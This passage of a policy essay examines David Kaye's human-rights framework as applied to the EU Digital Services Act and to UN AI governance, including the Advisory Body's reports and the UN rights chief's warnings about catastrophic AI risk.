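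Demotion is a harder case. The post stays up, but fewer people see it, and the author may never find out why if the platform does not send the explanation the DSA requires. The Commission would have to meet all three conditions to justify asking for demotion. It might meet them for a false post telling people to ignore an evacuation order during a wildfire, because the danger to life is immediate. Demoting a general denial that humans are warming the planet would be harder to justify, because any harm it does comes through years of public argument and voting, and human rights law gives political argument especially strong protection.

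The evidence would be hard to get. *DSA Risk Assessment*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found that platforms list many measures against risks but publish no baseline figures or amplification rates that would let outsiders check whether the measures work. Without such figures, nobody can show that a measure is necessary or useless.

In *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025), Meta's Oversight Board recommends limiting the pressure on lawful speech by using Article 19's three conditions to judge measures against systemic risks. This would bring Kaye's test directly into the DSA. The Commission would also have to define its aims more clearly, because a platform can't show that a restriction is necessary for an undefined aim.

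The parts of the DSA that protect users can also put pressure on lawful speech. Gript, an Irish news site, reported that the dispute settlement body User Rights had told TikTok to remove a video disputing the human causes of climate change. User Rights relied on TikTok's own ban on content that undermines scientific consensus. No regulator had ordered the removal, and User Rights could not enforce its decision, but in this case an appeals system that Kaye had wanted for users worked against a speaker.

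### The removal of lawful speech

In *The Digital Services Act*, Seamus Allen of the Irish think tank IIEA argues that the law may encourage platforms to remove truthful, legal and harmless content. Companies risk a fine if they leave up too much, but mostly just complaints from individual users if they remove too much. Kaye's clinic made the same argument about incentives in *Gonzalez*.

Jacob Mchangama, who heads the think tank The Future of Free Speech, shares the concern about lawful speech. Kaye cannot easily dismiss him as a partisan, because Mchangama criticises both European controls on content and the Trump administration in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He recalls that in 2012 Russia passed a nominal child protection law that let its media regulator block websites without a court order. Russia had far weaker courts than the EU, but the example is a warning about powers that governments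 introduce for sympathetic reasons.

The figures are inconclusive. According to Commission data reported by Gript, 99% of platforms' moderation actions in the first half of 2025 were based on their own terms and conditions. Defenders of the DSA can say that companies, not governments, are choosing what to remove. Critics can answer that companies write those terms with regulators in mind. Many of the actions presumably concerned spam, which even strong supporters of free speech are content to see removed. The Commission also counted nearly 50 million moderation decisions that platforms had reversed since the DSA began. This supports Kaye's point that the law helps speakers, though it also suggests that platforms make many mistakes.

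Ó Fathaigh (2025) found that the DSA makes illegal disinformation easier to remove, but can also protect users against the removal of other content that platforms classify as disinformation. Kaye's defense of the law relies on this protection being strong enough to offset the easier removal. Appeals help after a platform has acted, but they do little for someone who has stopped posting because they expect removal.

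### Managing risks instead of protecting rights

Agustina Del Campo, Nicolás Zara and Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte object more fundamentally that risk management is displacing rights. Article 19 requires the state to justify each restriction, but the DSA lists freedom of expression among several things at risk, alongside elections, public health and child safety, and companies must balance them. A company has to convince the Commission that it has done enough about the risks, without anyone having to convince a judge that a particular restriction was necessary.

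In his spyware testimony, Kaye objected to the same kind of balancing. He has a partial answer in the UN Guiding Principles. Under them, companies assess risks to protect people's rights, so risk assessment can supplement the three-part test rather than replace it.

So far, the practice is closer to what the critics fear. Liberties and EPD found that the platforms' reports paid little attention to chilling effects or minority voices. The Oversight Board's proposal to apply the test to the measures companies choose would fix some of this, but only if the Commission and the auditors adopted it.

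### Effects outside Europe

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, argues that European law restricts what Americans can say. In the transcript published by Jahangir and Lima-Strong (2025), he explains that platforms generally use one set of rules worldwide because separate rules are expensive and require them to track users' locations. If Europe makes a company tighten its rules, Americans get the tighter rules too. Jordan's main evidence was a letter Breton sent to Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned that he would use the DSA's full "toolbox" against any breaches.

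Price developed the argument at a second hearing in February 2026. In *Can't Run; Can't Hide* (2026), he claims that the DSA makes the most restrictive national law in Europe the standard for everyone. He cites a German who received a seven-month suspended sentence for a fake image of the interior minister holding a sign against free speech. Price argues that a company with 6% of its worldwide revenue at stake would rather remove such jokes everywhere than defend them.

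The legal part of this claim is too strong. The DSA does not make a post that is illegal in Germany illegal in Spain or Texas, and companies can block content in one country, as Facebook did in Thailand. The economic part is more plausible, especially for a platform's general rules and the design of its feeds, which are harder to vary by country than the decision to remove a single post.

Kaye replied in his testimony that American companies have no right to ignore the law in other countries. That is true, but Jordan's complaint also concerned American users, and Kaye's own 2018 objection to running a global platform on one country's law partly supports it. Consistent with that objection, Kaye could tell companies to apply European restrictions only in Europe, which would answer Jordan better than pointing to the Trump administration's record.

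### Enforcement and the American response

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives three grounds: X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it gave researchers poor access to data. Price called the fine punishment for X's commitment to free speech, but none of the grounds required X to remove an opinion, and none concerned the Trump interview.

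Price also predicted that the next fines would be against X over illegal content. In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok, X's chatbot, and widened an existing one into how X handles systemic risks. But the larger fines that followed were against two Chinese marketplaces. The Commission fined Temu €200 million over illegal goods, and Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, reported that it fined AliExpress a record €550 million in July for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe products. In October the Commission accepted a plan from Temu. The plan includes measuring whether Temu's safeguards work and checking whether its recommendations spread illegal products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

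American companies also remain under pressure. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, describes a growing concern with children's safety and addictive design. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. These cases involve speech more than cases about counterfeit goods do, because a platform's design affects what people see, but they still differ from orders to delete lawful opinions.

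The US government has opposed the DSA on both trade and free speech grounds. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign technology laws, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to campaign against the DSA. In December the State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. The Good Lobby's *Hands Off Europe's Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes the wider effort as a coordinated campaign by the administration, far-right groups and parts of the technology industry.

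Kaye has also said that American critics of European regulation often argue in bad faith, according to Daily Journal's *In the Counsel's Chair*. The entry bans give him some support, because the government that imposed them objects to foreign pressure on speech but was punishing people partly for their advocacy. But some of the DSA's critics are European civil society groups. ADF International's *EU ignores free speech concerns in review of censorial Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that more than 50 of them had complained about vague terms such as "systemic risks" before the Commission published its first formal review of the law in November 2025. In March 2026, Kaye lectured at the Commission in Brussels on digital regulation and the protection of free expression.

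## Applying the human rights framework to AI governance

The recommendation and moderation systems that the DSA regulates are forms of artificial intelligence, and Kaye had already written about them as Special Rapporteur. His report to the UN General Assembly, *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (Kaye, 2018), was a companion to that year's report on content moderation. He defined AI as a "constellation" of techniques that let computers help with or take over human tasks such as making decisions. He called artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses people in many fields, "still-distant" and said little more about it.

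### The 2018 report on AI

Kaye looked at three uses of AI:

- choosing what people see in search results, news feeds and recommendations
- finding posts to remove and accounts to suspend
- profiling people in order to aim advertisements and political messages at them

Instagram's DeepText filter treated "Mexican" as a slur because its training data linked the word with "illegal". Facebook's targeting tools let employers hide job advertisements from older workers.

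Kaye treated the ranking of content as a matter of freedom of opinion as well as freedom of expression. Ranking affects expression less obviously than removing a post does, because a search engine that puts a page far down its results has not silenced anyone. Freedom of opinion includes the freedom to form an opinion by one's own reasoning. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, had held that this requires freedom from undue coercion. In a case brought by a South Korean prisoner, it found that even offers of better treatment can interfere with this freedom.

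Kaye thought AI curation might differ from older forms of influence, such as newspaper front pages and advertising, because a handful of companies handled most searches, users could hardly opt out, and nobody outside those companies knew how the ranking worked. People could easily mistake the results for an objective picture of a subject.

The choice of category has large legal consequences because the right to hold opinions allows no restrictions, so a ranking system that interfered with it could not be justified. The outcome therefore depends on where persuasion ends and interference begins, which Kaye did not specify. He had hardly any court rulings to draw on and admitted that he had more questions than answers. On this point, he asked only that companies explain how they choose and personalise content and how they look for bias. This is a modest demand to base on an absolute right, but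 a broad definition of interference would also cover ordinary newspaper editing.

Kaye recommended that states and companies assess an AI system's effects on human rights before buying, developing or using it. They should consult the people it will affect and publish the results, and independent experts should then audit the system regularly. Companies objected that audits would expose trade secrets. Kaye replied that they could deposit their algorithms with a trusted third party or show them to a regulator in confidence, as makers of gambling machines already did in Australia and New Zealand.

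Kaye also wanted companies to tell people when an AI system was deciding what they saw, and to publish how often it removed posts, how often human moderators agreed with it and how often users' challenges succeeded. He thought a person should review complaints, but some companies were automating their complaints systems too.

Kaye did not recommend a general AI law because he feared it would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. He thought rules for particular uses, or existing data protection law, might work better. He also warned that companies and governments often promoted codes of ethics to avoid regulation. A British parliamentary committee had just published a 200-page report on AI that did not mention human rights.

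In 2018 Kaye wrote that algorithms could not detect irony or judge cultural context, but current language models can often do both. His case for notice and appeal did not depend only on poor accuracy, though. Even if a system is very accurate, a user who loses an account needs to know why and needs someone to appeal to when the system is wrong.

### The review of the UN's interim report

In *The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights*, published by Devex in December 2023, Kaye worried that governments competing to lead on AI regulation would miss the main dangers to human rights. He cited President Biden's executive order, Chinese rules requiring AI to uphold "core socialist values", the EU's unfinished AI Act and the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit. He was more hopeful about the Council of Europe, whose draft AI treaty promised to put human rights at the centre.

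That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had announced an AI Advisory Body of 39 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, which published an interim report two months later. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) agreed that a small number of companies and states held most of the power over AI, including the data, computing capacity and skilled people, while the harms fell unevenly and often on poorer countries. In Kaye's view, American, European or Chinese rules would do little for people elsewhere. The UN could represent those people, and it already had a body of law that its members had accepted.

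Kaye argued that the Advisory Body had not followed through on its own view that AI governance should rest on international law. By his account, it never mentioned the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) or the UN Guiding Principles. He called the omission of OHCHR "glaring" because the office and the Human Rights Council's experts had worked on AI for years. He counted his own 2018 report as part of that work, so he was partly defending his own approach.

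Kaye was also puzzled that a report so concerned with concentrated power had nothing on competition law. Instead, the Advisory Body recommended "interoperability", meaning that different countries' AI rules should be compatible. Kaye asked why. Predictable rules suit multinational companies, but a country with strong views on data protection might have good reasons to keep different ones. He had recommended interoperability himself in 2018, but he meant technical interoperability, which lets services work with one another and makes users less tied to a dominant company.

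His last main objection was about who takes part. The interim report praised "collaboration" with people outside government. Kaye thought this could mean very little, and wanted civil society groups, academics and technical experts to have accredited places in any new forum, with the right to chair its committees. Otherwise, states would make the decisions and large companies would keep their private access to those states.

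His smaller criticisms were that the Advisory Body had said little about AI's demand for energy and minerals, and that it wanted both to protect personal data and to make more data available without saying which should take priority when the two conflict.

### What the final report changed

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) bears on each of Kaye's main objections:

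| Kaye's objection | The final report |
|---|---|
| No mention of OHCHR | OHCHR could lend staff to a new UN AI office, help with technical standards and advise on human rights accountability |
| No mention of the Guiding Principles | A short reference to them as UN experience in dealing with companies |
| Nothing on competition law | A possible workshop topic, with enforcement left to national and regional authorities |
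| No reasons given for interoperability | It would prevent a race to the bottom, reduce friction between countries' rules and help with incidents that cross borders |
| No assured place for civil society | A possible part in a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and seats on the board of a proposed AI fund |

OHCHR gained a supporting role, not the central one Kaye had asked for. The Advisory Body suggested a steering committee to speed up the UN's work on AI, led by the new AI office with the UN agencies for telecommunications, trade and development, and education and culture. OHCHR could join only as one of the "other relevant" bodies. The Advisory Body refers to the Guiding Principles but does not explain what an AI company should do to follow them. The wording on civil society is weak, since groups "could be invited" to workshops and one part of each dialogue "might" draw on their views.

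Some of the Advisory Body's reasons for interoperability are good. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, had told it that inconsistent standards raise their costs, so Kaye was wrong to suggest that only multinationals benefit. The danger of a race to the bottom is an argument for minimum standards, but it does not show that a country with stricter rules than its neighbours should align its rules with theirs. Kaye's question about data also remained unanswered, because the proposed global data framework would not define how existing data rights apply internationally.

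These changes cannot be attributed to Kaye's review. The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions and found that its principle on international law and human rights had the strongest support from every kind of contributor. It concluded that human rights "must be at the centre" of AI governance. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the Advisory Body's work, noted in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the guiding principles themselves had not changed since the interim report.

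In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance, which were versions of the Advisory Body's first two proposals. The Advisory Body had decided against an international agency with enforcement powers because few governments wanted to pay for one.

Other UN bodies did the detailed work on the Guiding Principles. In 2025 OHCHR gave the Human Rights Council a report on how they apply to technology companies, with a focus on AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *OHCHR report was presented on the application of guiding principles*. At the same session, a UN working group set out how governments and businesses should follow them when buying and using AI systems, as ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* reported. Irene Khan, Kaye's successor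 as Special Rapporteur, returned to AI and free expression in a report she presented in June 2026, and GICJ (2026) summarised the debate. These bodies took up the subject Kaye had found missing, but they advise and report, and cannot make companies comply.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Kaye praised the interim report for concentrating on discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. He thought this did "a real service" to a debate that had focused too much on "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools".

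On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, reported that Türk wanted urgent safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. Kaye had wanted Türk's office at the centre of AI governance, but he had also been glad to see the UN avoid this kind of warning.

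The contrast between Türk and Kaye is only partial. In February 2026 Türk warned about inequality, bias and "real-world harm", Sharma reported from India in *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards* (2026). The risks his office named in September included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). These are grave but fall well short of human extinction. Kaye was writing two and a half years earlier about much weaker AI systems, and may not use the same words today.

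There is still a choice about whether to put present harms or future risks first. Existing law already applies to present harms, their victims can describe what happened, and governments can test whether a remedy works. Talk of a distant disaster can also draw attention away from people who are losing jobs or benefits to a faulty system now. In May 2024 the Advisory Body surveyed 348 AI experts about the following 18 months, and 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the information people rely on. Fewer than half felt the same about unintended actions by AI systems. The time limit matters, though, because someone who expects little danger within 18 months could still expect a great deal within ten years.

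The case for Türk's emphasis is that courts and regulators usually learn from what has gone wrong, and some harms leave no chance to do so. The Advisory Body concentrated on near-term risks but conceded that waiting for a threat to appear might make any response too late. It suggested that governments might need stronger institutions if developers were close to building AI that nobody could control or contain.

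Kaye's framework applies to catastrophic risks from AI more than his remark about science fiction suggests. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreparable if it delayed. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would take priority on both grounds. States also have a duty to protect life against foreseeable threats, including threats from companies.

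The tools in the 2018 report would also help. Kaye wanted systems to be assessed before development as well as before release, along with outside audits and disclosure of known failure modes. Remedy, the last part of his framework, would be worth little after a catastrophe, so preventing harm would depend almost entirely on the earlier checks. In a later report, OHCHR went further and said that states should ban particular uses, or not deploy certain systems, where they cannot reduce the risks effectively, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. This resembles Kaye's argument for banning spyware, but it would be harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in only a few situations.

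Human rights law doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a government should stop a company from training a model, or which tests would show that the model is safe. Answering those questions requires technical evidence and a political decision about how much risk to accept. The law sets clearer limits on how a government may respond. If a government cited catastrophic risk to censor AI research or to read everyone's conversations with chatbots, it would have a legitimate aim but would still have to prove that the measure was necessary, as with the proposed TikTok ban.

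Catastrophic risk also weakens Kaye's case for letting countries' rules differ. If one country forbids a dangerous kind of system and a company builds it in another, the ban doesn't protect anyone. The Advisory Body similarly wrote that red lines for AI would be enforceable only with worldwide support. Countries can still safely make different choices about most uses of AI, such as deciding who sees a job advertisement.

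The two positions are closest on power, because a few companies that answer to nobody are a problem both for people whom their systems treat unfairly today and for people who fear what those systems may become. Türk complained that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI, and he asked the countries that host AI development and supply its materials to agree on international red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Kaye had made concentrated power the standard for judging the interim report.

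### AI as part of a free speech programme

Kaye's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is about free speech in general. It begins with Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Munich, which accused European governments of abandoning free speech. Kaye argues that populist politicians have reduced free speech to speakers' right to be left alone, so that any regulation looks like censorship. He wants to "reclaim" free speech through Article 19, which also protects people who seek and receive information.

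The essay lists "guardrails on AI" alongside transparency from large technology companies, independent and public media, and action against disinformation and hate. Kaye does not say what the guardrails should be. Disclosure, outside audits and a ban on some kinds of system could all count, and they raise very different questions under the three-part test. The essay's emphasis on audiences connects the guardrails to his 2018 report, because an AI system that decides what people see affects them as listeners even if it never removes anything they say.

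In November 2026 GNI, where Kaye had been an academic member since 2024, advised the new UN Special Rapporteur, Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, on strategic priorities. Anjum (2026) summarised the advice in *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur*. GNI's main concerns were governments' growing powers over data and communications, and digital policymaking that excludes people. It accepted that governments may have good reasons to act on harmful AI-generated content or to protect children, but warned that badly designed measures could damage privacy, anonymity and access to information. It asked for human rights assessments, clear laws, independent oversight, and usable alternatives where essential services rely on AI.

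Most of this could have come from Kaye's 2018 report, although the summary does not name him. GNI's advice focuses on what governments might do wrong with AI, which is natural given its remit and the companies on its board. In his report, by contrast, Kaye asked as much of the companies that build AI as he did of governments.
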